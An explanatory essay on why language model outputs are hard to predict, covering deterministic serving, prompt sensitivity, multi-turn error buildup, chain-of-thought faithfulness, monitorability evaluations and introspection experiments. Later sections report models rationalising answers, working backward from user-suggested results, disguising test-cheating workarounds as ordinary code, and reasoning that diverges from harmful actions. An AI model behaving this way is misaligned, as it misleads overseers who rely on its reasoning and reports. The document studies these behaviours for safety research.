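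Until recently, the main objection to deterministic serving was that it was slow. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling 10 ordinary requests at once produced 845 tokens a second, and adding an eleventh raised this to 931. If the eleventh request needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower programs and the rate fell to 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74% from batch-invariant programs.

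Both teams found ways around this. Gond's system writes tokens with the fast programs, then checks them in fixed-size groups, where the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the system goes back and continues from the last one that matched. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back. *CoRun* keeps the ordinary fast programs for most operations and pads the batch so that its size doesn't change.

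Many fast GPU programs already give the same result for any batch size, but outputs can change when the server switches between programs as its load changes. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, takes a simpler approach by fixing the choice of program in advance to suit the expected traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the usual software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. However, the settings have to suit the traffic. In the worst case, settings tuned for one kind of traffic made another kind take about four times as long as necessary.

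The guarantee is also limited to one installation, because changing the GPU model can change the results even with batch-invariant programs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes using only operations that every GPU rounds in the same standard way.

Developers also want determinism for reinforcement learning, where one program usually writes the answers and another recalculates the probability of each token before adjusting the weights. Both use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ. In one of Xin's tests with ordinary software, the two programs agreed exactly on 1% to 48% of tokens. In another, on a small model and a training setup that researchers already knew to be unstable, the reward rose to 0.73 and then fell to 0.44. With Detent it reached 0.84. Thinking Machines Lab saw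 a similar collapse but found that a statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented it, so exact agreement is not the only solution. According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek now uses batch-invariant programs to train its V4 models.

Customers of commercial services get weaker promises. OpenAI's guide describes a seed setting that gives "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, along with a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when the company changes its systems. Microsoft says some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint match. Google Cloud promises only a best effort in *Content generation parameters*. Cohere promises the same tokens for the same seed until it updates the model. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that OpenAI has marked the seed setting as deprecated and that its newer interface doesn't include one.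 For now, people who need exact repetition are best off running an open model on their own machines.

### What exact repetition does not explain

Engineers can make a language model give exactly the same output every time it receives the same prompt, and doing so now slows the model only slightly. This removes only the unpredictability that comes from chance.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Qin and colleagues define a deterministic system as one that gives identical scores and tokens for the same prompt, settings and starting random state. They point out that such a system can still compute something other than what the model's designers intended. For example, a deterministic system that produces a made-up citation will produce the same one whenever it runs under the same conditions.

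Repeated identical answers can also hide how close the model came to giving a different one. With batch-invariant programs, the model will give Feynman's birthplace in the same words 1,000 times out of 1,000, although an equally valid order of addition might have produced the other phrase. A user can better judge how close the choice was by looking at the probabilities of the leading tokens, where a service provides them, or by running the prompt many times with different seeds.

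Reproducible outputs help researchers who study a model's internal workings. If they change one activation and run the prompt again, they can be sure that any difference in the output comes from their change and not from the server's load. An auditor with the same model and setup can likewise rerun a request to check that a company produced the answer it reported. But researchers still have to find the procedure behind the answer. Nanda and colleagues had to do this for their modular addition network, even though it gave the same answer to the same pair of numbers every time.

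## Why small changes to a prompt can change the answer

Deterministic serving guarantees the same output only for exactly the same prompt. If a user adds a space, swaps two answer options or writes "large" instead of "big", the network receives different numbers and does a different calculation. The answer usually stays the same, but sometimes it changes even though the two prompts would mean the same thing to a reader.

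### From an extra space to a different answer

Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "yes" with and without a space in front are separate tokens, each with its own list of numbers. A typo can split a common word into several uncommon fragments. Swapping two options in a multiple-choice question keeps the same words but changes their order and the letter that stands for each of those answers.

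In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a change to the prompt doesn't affect the activations of earlier tokens. Attention carries the difference forward and can change the activations of every later token. At the end of the prompt, the model's scores for the next token are slightly different.

Suppose a model must answer "Yes" or "No", and the scores are 2.00 for "Yes" and 1.95 for "No". At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of 51%. If an extra space in the prompt lowers the score for "Yes" by 0.1, the probability falls to 49%. A user who samples at random would hardly notice, but with greedy decoding the answer changes from always "Yes" to always "No". If the scores had been 5 and 1, the greedy answer would still be "Yes" after the same shift.

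Rounding errors can also change the answer when the top scores are nearly tied, but a change of wording usually shifts the scores much more. A new format can also shift the scores in the same direction on many questions. If "Yes" leads by less than 0.1 on a fifth of the questions, a format that lowers the score for "Yes" by 0.1 will reverse those answers.

### Formatting and the problem of rigid scoring

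*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how prompt formatting affected the models of the time. It tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each in 10 randomly chosen, equivalent formats that varied capital letters, separators and the numbering of options. The instruction and the worked examples stayed the same. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest was 76 points, for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. Larger models and extra examples did not remove the problem. No format was best for every model, so changing the format could also change which of two models looked better.

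Sclar's main scoring method took the allowed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity researchers have reported comes from this kind of scoring and from programs that accept only one exact form of an answer. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and greedy decoding. When they compared probabilities on a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma wrote out its answers and a second language model judged whether they meant the same as the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On math problems, a scoring program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

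This is a strong objection to the largest figures from 2023, but it concerns average accuracy. Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On the hardest science questions, the share was only 52%. If a new wording turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, the average stays the same even though ten answers have changed. Those changes matter to someone asking a single question, even if someone comparing models can ignore them.

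### Measurements on newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, six multiple-choice tests with small changes to the text. Typos, odd spacing and similar changes to words lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 9.3 points and Claude's by 6.5. Paraphrases lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points and Claude's by 0.4. These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect because they are for the worst change of each type, and the lowest of several noisy scores would usually be below the original score even if the changes had no effect. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning.

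Romanou and colleagues then separated the effect of a question's difficulty from a model's sensitivity to wording. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right scores 50%, and its results vary only between questions. A model can also score 50% by getting every question right under half of the wordings, so that its results vary only between wordings. For real models, wording accounted for up to half of the variance. This is an upper limit because the team ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of wording from chance.

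*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that changing the prompt made almost no difference on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt simply asked the question, another told the model to reason like an expert instructor, and a third allowed only a letter as the answer. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference either. The models Ku tested reasoned before answering and read clean text, which probably explains most of the contrast with *Brittlebench*. Scores near 98% also leave little room for variation.

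The newest models still fail on some simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks such as counting coffee mugs in a picture or following a formatting rule. It used 136 groups of four prompts. The prompts in a group require the same skill but differ in details like names or layout, and sometimes in the right answer. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, but the chance that it got all four prompts in a group right four times each was 92.4%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%.

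If Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on each attempt, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It does better because its failures are concentrated in a few prompts that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

When one of the top 12 models failed in a group of four prompts, it usually had trouble with only one and got the other three right every time. Models from different companies often failed on the same prompt. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same prompt. Across all 18 models, that prompt had 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three together had 11 in 324. Reviewers had checked that all four prompts followed the same logic, so a person would have had little reason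 to expect this one to be harder.

Sometimes a model gives the same answer when a change to the prompt should have led to a different one. In 8% of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues examined, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed an altered detail, or accepted a false premise. Most of the wrong answers involved misreading pictures. They kept only prompts that had caused an earlier model to fail at least once, so none of these rates apply to everyday use.

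In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which use tools to complete tasks, and found that two years of new releases had improved reliability much less than accuracy. The researchers scored consistency between runs as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

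### How errors build up in a conversation

In a conversation, the prompt for each reply includes everything the model has already written. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues studied what happens when users give instructions bit by bit. They split 600 complete instructions into short pieces and had a second language model play the user, revealing at most one piece per message. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models.

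In one example, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say 3 hours, and that wrong answer stays in the text it uses for its next reply. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early and then relied too much on their earlier attempts.

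Models performed 39% worse on average when they received instructions in pieces over several messages than when they received complete instructions. With all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had not removed much information.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation 10 times to find out whether the models had become worse or just more erratic. They call the 90th percentile of the scores *aptitude* and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles *unreliability*. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task.

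These measures may understate the loss of ability. Four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 0 for a wrong answer and 100 for a right one. On these tasks, a model that succeeds in 8 out of 10 runs and one that succeeds in 2 out of 10 both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A large fall in the success rate can therefore raise unreliability without lowering aptitude.

Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability to 2.8 points with complete instructions, but in conversations about 30 points remained, even when the simulated user also ran at zero. A small difference in an early reply can affect what the user reveals next, and both then affect the rest of the conversation. Repeating all the information at the end raised GPT-4o's average from 59 to 77, still well below the 91 it scored when it got the same pieces in one message at the start. Users whose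 conversation has gone wrong are probably better off starting a new one with everything in the first message.

The models in that experiment are now old, and later findings are more complicated. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the same two measures to question answering. When models answered from memory, aptitude fell in conversations and unreliability stayed the same. When they could retrieve documents, aptitude held up and unreliability rose sharply. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, rather than to a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) partly supports this explanation. It reports that small open models can recover most of the loss by training on their own answers to complete instructions,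 which suggests that they could already do the tasks.

### Consistent errors and random ones

Statisticians divide error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which differs from run to run. If the error is squared, the two parts add up exactly:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers the question twice.

| Answers | Average squared error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
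|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 11 and 13 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% |

Averaging many answers helps in the second case but not in the first. In the third, averaging sets of four independent answers would cut the variance to 0.25 without changing the bias.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use this division to ask how advanced AI systems will fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal has high bias, while one that does something different each time has high variance. They call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. They took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and usually applied a version of the formula for probabilities. On the multiple-choice tests, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance on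 those tests includes some sensitivity to prompts.

The share of error that came from variance rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, though accuracy was about the same.

The results for model size were mixed. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion weights, the share of error that came from variance fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose slightly on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance.

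Kelly's much newer results fit the pattern for easy questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate rose only from 97.8% to 97.9% when it had four tries instead of one, so nearly all its failures were on questions it got wrong every time. The smaller GPT-6 Luna improved from 74.8% to 85.4%.

Critics objected mainly to the word "incoherence" and to what the team concluded from it. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that a model with tiny errors counts as highly incoherent if its bias is smaller than its variance, and that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. One of the researchers agreed that the term was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

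In the discussion under the post, Sohl-Dickstein, a senior member of the team, said the relationship with size was complex but defended the result for task length as extremely robust. The correlation looks solid, but its cause is less clear. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that on many questions, a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one. The effect would then come from the questions, and comparing attempts at the same question would not rule out this explanation.

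The measure helps in deciding whether to run a model again and combine the answers, but it does not show how often the model fails or how much harm a failure would do. It is also weak evidence that future systems won't pursue harmful goals, because a system that makes very few errors of either kind could still cause harm if its developers trained it toward the wrong goal. The team acknowledges this last limitation.

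### Whether prediction is impossible in principle

Each forward pass of a current language model is a finite calculation, so anyone with the weights, the prompt, the seed and deterministic software can work out the whole answer. Some writers argue that no amount of research could make advanced AI predictable, but for these models that can't be true in the most literal sense. Working out the answer this way means running the model, though, so the important question is whether anyone can predict the answer with less work, or without knowing the exact prompt.

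Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is often cited here. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever prints "yes". No general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it ever prints "yes". You could take any program, suppress its output and add an instruction to print "yes" when it finishes. The modified program would print "yes" only if the original stops, so you could use the checker to solve the problem that Turing showed to be impossible in general.

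Rice's theorem depends on programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. A language model with a maximum length for prompts and answers has only finitely many possible prompts, and each answer takes a limited number of steps. In principle, a tester could find out whether any prompt produces a dangerous answer by trying them all, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to test. An agent that can write and run programs without limits on time or memory is closer to the programs the theorem covers. Even then, the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, so people can still prove things about a particular one.

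Stephen Wolfram studied simple rules that repeatedly update a row of black and white cells. He argued that some of them have no general shortcut, so the only way to find a distant row is to calculate all the rows before it. He called this *computational irreducibility*. It may well apply to the exact text of a long answer, where one changed token can alter everything that follows. But Wolfram's examples don't prove it for trained networks, and some networks clearly have shortcuts. Anyone can predict the output of Nanda's modular addition network by adding two numbers and taking the remainder. A process can also have a predictable overall result even when its details are unpredictable. For example, Astra's track record is enough to predict that it will probably count the coffee mugs correctly.

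In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) and again in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that no person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. He reasons that anyone who could predict its decisions could also make them, and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

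The argument's weak step is the assumption that anyone who can predict a decision must be smart enough to make it. A person with a copy of the system could predict its decisions by running the copy, without understanding any of them. If Yampolskiy replied that the copy is doing the predicting, the argument would apply only to people without such help, and it would show only that they can't predict every decision. A weak chess player can correctly expect a grandmaster to recapture a queen, and can be even more confident that the grandmaster will win.

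Yampolskiy also writes that any physical system that "could be mapped onto a Turing Machine" will be unpredictable. Taken literally, this would make even the school method for adding two numbers unpredictable. But he defines unpredictability only as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict a system's specific actions, and he accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance.

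## Whether a model can explain its own answer

Users can ask a model how it reached an answer, but its explanation may not match its computation. When asked how it worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku describes the method taught in school, which includes carrying the 1. The attribution graph for this sum showed that the model instead combined a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit.

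An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. Haiku's explanation isn't faithful, though it is mathematically sound and would help a child learn to add.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. Pre-training text contains many explanations of addition, most of them about carrying, and a network lowers its loss by predicting how they continue. The text also contains finished sums, where the network lowers its loss by predicting the right digits, whatever method it uses. Neither task tests whether the network's explanation matches its activations. Human raters don't check this either, and would probably prefer the familiar account of carrying to a confusing one about parallel estimates, even if the latter were true.

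Haiku gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought, by contrast, comes before the final answer, so later forward passes can use it. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before it adds the tens may be using the carry.

Whether a model's written steps match its computation varies from problem to problem. When Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's work on a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, they found features for the square root of 64, which fits the written steps. When Claude needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no evidence of. Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding features, because the tracing tools may have missed it. When a user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backward from it. Suppose the last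 step is to multiply a cosine by 5, and the user suggests that the result is 4. A model can divide 4 by 5, write that the cosine is 0.8, and then present 4 as the result of the multiplication.

Occasionally a reader can see the problem from the text alone. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a model asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. The written reasoning gives the product as 6 and the sum, wrongly, as 23, then concludes that the answer is yes because 6 > 5. The 5 is the correct sum, but it can't have come from the line that gave 23. A model that says yes to every question about prime numbers would also get this one right, whatever steps it wrote.

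### Testing explanations with hints

Most unfaithful reasoning contains no such slip, so researchers test for it by planting an influence. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model's answer changes from B to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. This test requires no access to the model's weights.

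Turpin and colleagues published an influential study of this kind in 2023. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), it showed that a model can take its answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and use its chain of thought to rationalize that answer. Models at that time had not gone through the reinforcement learning that produced later reasoning models.

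In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) ran an existing version of the test on three reasoning models and several non-reasoning ones. When a cue influenced its answer, DeepSeek's R1 described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The other non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also did much worse than the reasoning models.

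Chua and Evans found some evidence that training with reward models makes explanations less faithful. That would make sense if a reward model scores "I chose C because you suggested it" lower than a confident argument for C. R1's reasoning training used mostly checkable answers, which puts less pressure on the model to produce reasoning that looks good. Chua and Evans note that they measured only one aspect of faithfulness, whether a model can describe a cue's influence on its answer.

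Even for that one aspect, how faithful a model appears depends heavily on the cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A helpful hint agrees with what a correct solution would find anyway, so there may often have been little reason to mention it.

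Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to opposite questions. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and if the model does this regularly, something other than the arguments probably determines its answers. Reasoning models generally did better than ordinary ones here too, but were not entirely faithful.

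### What a missing hint shows

A model's answer can change by chance, which makes the results of the hint test harder to interpret. Suppose researchers ask 100 questions twice without a hint, and the model happens to switch to option C on 5 of them. If they add a hint favoring C the second time, the model switches on 25. The hint then accounts for only about 20 of the 25 switches. A perfectly faithful model would mention the hint in about 20 cases, so dividing mentions by switches would give it a score of 80%.

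Leaving the hint out of an explanation also doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the answer. The hint might lead a model to check option C first, and the model might then choose C because it finds a good argument for it. Its explanation would omit one cause of the answer but correctly report another. If the argument had failed, the model might have gone back to B.

Researchers can test this more directly by changing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If an early step reads "12 apples" and researchers change it to "13 apples", a model that relies on that step should give a different final answer. In the 2023 experiments by Lanham and colleagues, models could often still reach the correct answer after researchers shortened or damaged the reasoning,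 which suggests they did not need all of it. But a model may also correct a mistake without writing the correction down. In that case, the right answer still depends on the model having read the step. An unchanged answer is therefore harder to interpret than one that changes with the step.

*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* questions more broadly why a language model should have to list every influence on its answer. A complete list might be extremely long, and nobody expects people to give one for their own decisions.

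Psychologists have long known that people's explanations of their own choices leave out important causes. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they chose based on quality and did not mention position. Like Haiku, they gave a reason that would sound sensible.

The comparison with people fails in at least two ways. Someone who explains addition by carrying the 1 probably learned to add that way, in the same lessons that taught the explanation. Haiku learned its explanation from people's writing and its method from being trained to get the digits right, so we have much less reason to expect the two to match. The shoppers also gave their reasons after choosing, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before its answer. The chain of thought can help produce the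 answer, so in that respect it may be better evidence than a shopper's explanation.

A partial explanation is enough for many purposes. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that researchers should care more about *monitorability*, or how well someone reading a model's reasoning can identify particular properties of its behavior. For example, a company that wants to catch a coding model cheating on its tests needs the reasoning to reveal the cheating, but not to explain how the model chose its variable names.

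The LessWrong post *What faithfulness metrics should general claims about CoT* argues that monitorability matters but probably isn't enough, because a model's reasoning could let a reader predict what it will do and still hide the most important reason for doing it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a hint-based measure of faithfulness in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The post's author accepts that measure for a research paper but would be uneasy if companies used something similar to make general claims about a new model's faithfulness. That caution seems right, given how much R1's results varied with the type of hint.

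### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Written reasoning is most informative when the model couldn't have solved the task without it. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out one after another in a single forward pass. Suppose the task is to square each of 20 numbers, keep the last two digits of each square, and add up the results. A model may be able to do a few of these steps internally. If it writes down each result, the next forward pass can start from there and has only a little more to do.

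A reader who sees those results therefore sees part of the actual calculation. The Jacobian lens experiments fit this account, since removing hidden steps hurt performance on math problems less when the model wrote out its working. For an easy question, the model may have settled on an answer before writing anything, and almost any written reasoning could then follow without changing the result.

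*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes supervising AI systems by reading their chains of thought as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations wrote the paper jointly.

Training could make a model's written reasoning less reliable as an explanation of its answer. If the reward depends on that reasoning, the model could learn to leave out anything a scorer dislikes. Developers can avoid scoring the reasoning, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, warns that they may still influence it indirectly.

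Developers may also score a model's chain of thought by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function during training. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. This exposure makes the models' reasoning harder to trust as an independent record, though it doesn't by itself show that they learned to hide anything.

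The second threat, which the FAR.AI talk describes as probably the most worrying, is that developers might adopt designs that do more of their reasoning in activations and less in text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI has used such a design, known as recurrent depth or a looped transformer, in part of GPT-6 Astra. A looped transformer passes its activations through some of the same layers several times, so it can carry out more steps before it writes a token. This saves computing power, but nobody can read the extra steps as text.

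### Less to read in newer models

Companies now measure monitorability when they release a model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduces 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. A second model, the monitor, reads what the first one wrote and answers a question about it. In some tests, the researchers make a change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the model's output has some measurable property, such as containing code that cheats on a test.

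A monitor's score has to count both missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI uses g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that gets 80% of the first group right and 90% of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything gets 100% of the first group right but none of the second, so it scores zero.

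OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the monitor could read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also more often writes no reasoning, or almost none. When its reasoning was longer, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed.

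In a test called Patient Opinion, changing a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. Astra's chain of thought revealed less about the change's influence than Sol's did, although its final answers acknowledged the change more often. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often presented a similar workaround as ordinary code organization. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

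The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves competition math problems without writing any reasoning. It estimated the model's *time horizon*, meaning how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate, but OpenAI's tests also showed a large increase in what the model can do without written reasoning. For more tasks than before, then, the model's text need not contain the calculation behind its answer.

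The institute also told both models to follow a constraint on how they wrote their reasoning. Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, though compliance became much harder over long stretches of reasoning. A chain of thought is weaker evidence of how a model reached an answer if the model can shape it at will. OpenAI is quite confident that changes to Astra's architecture did not cause its increased control over its reasoning, but that assurance doesn't cover the overall decline in monitorability.

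So far, Astra seems to need to write something a monitor can recognize when a task is too hard to do without writing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning for one problem inside ordinary text about another. The institute found Astra's reasoning compressed and sometimes unclear, but generally possible to understand.

Claude Mythos 5.2 shows the same shift toward unwritten reasoning. *Claude Mythos system card*, a blog post about an earlier version, quotes Anthropic's warning that stronger reasoning within a single forward pass makes hidden strategic thinking more plausible. It reports that when the earlier version continued harmful actions in tests, its written reasoning differed from its actions 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6.

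### Asking a model about an implanted concept

In all these tests, researchers have to infer what happened inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this by putting a known pattern into the activations and asking the model about it. To find a pattern for "dust", he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. He added a multiple of the pattern to the activations at one layer in some trials and nothing in others.

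To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought, name the right concept and stay coherent. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could base the report on an odd word already in its answer. In one failed trial, the model reported detecting nothing, wrote the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then reported that something was strange.

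Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, reporting the injected thought in about 20% of trials. That figure comes from the layer and injection strength that worked best, so it probably overstates their ability slightly. None of the commercial models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms, and no model with only pre-training detected injected thoughts at a higher rate than it gave false alarms.

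Zero false alarms in 100 trials doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of 3%, because at that rate 100 trials would still produce none about 5% of the time (0.97^100 is 0.048). If researchers injected a concept in 100 of 200 trials, a 3% rate would mean about 20 correct reports and 3 false ones, so a report would be right 87% of the time. But if only one conversation in 100 contained an unusual pattern, 10,000 conversations would produce about 20 correct reports and 297 false ones. A self-report that works well in this experiment could therefore be nearly useless for finding rare problems in ordinary use, unless the false-alarm rate is much lower than 100 trials can establish.

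The injection does not seem to make the model more likely to say yes in general. When Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, it did not say yes more often. The model also succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing. This makes it less likely that the pattern only pushed the model to talk about dust, and that claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to do so. Random patterns also caused detections in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were much stronger.

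Most trials failed. In one, the injected concept was "ocean" and the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection affected the text, but the model did not report it. Stronger injections often made the answers incoherent. The results also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognized the concept.

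Noticing an injected thought and identifying it are separate abilities, and a follow-up paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), grades them separately. A model that reports an injected thought but names an unrelated concept gets credit only for noticing it. Even when a model gets both right, it may invent the rest of its report. Opus 4.1 often added that the thought felt intense or artificial, and sometimes described emotions. The experiment gives no way to check these descriptions.

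Lindsey does not know what mechanism produces the successes, and accepts that it could be shallow and narrowly specialized. A model might have a general way to detect when a pattern doesn't fit its context, and be able to put that pattern into words. Explaining how it added 36 and 59 would be much harder, because it would have to report how several patterns affected one another.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it did something. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on the text of the conversation. The second answer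 was false, because Lindsey had inserted the word himself.

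## What users can see and how well they predict a model

Lindsey was able to check Opus 4.1's account of itself because he could read and change its activations. An ordinary user of a hosted model, which runs on a company's computers, sees little more than the prompt and the reply. The company could disclose most of what the user can't see. Even if it published everything, users would still face the kind of opacity that Burrell attributed to the scale and form of the computation.

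### What a hosted service leaves out

| | User of a hosted model | User who runs downloaded weights | Still hard to know with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden | Visible | What procedure they carry out |
| Activations | Hidden | Visible for every run | What most of the patterns mean |
| Training data | Mostly hidden | Usually hidden too | Which examples led to a behavior |
| System instructions | Hidden unless the company publishes them | The user writes them | How the model will apply them |
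| Written reasoning | Often only a summary | Visible in full | Whether it matches the computation |
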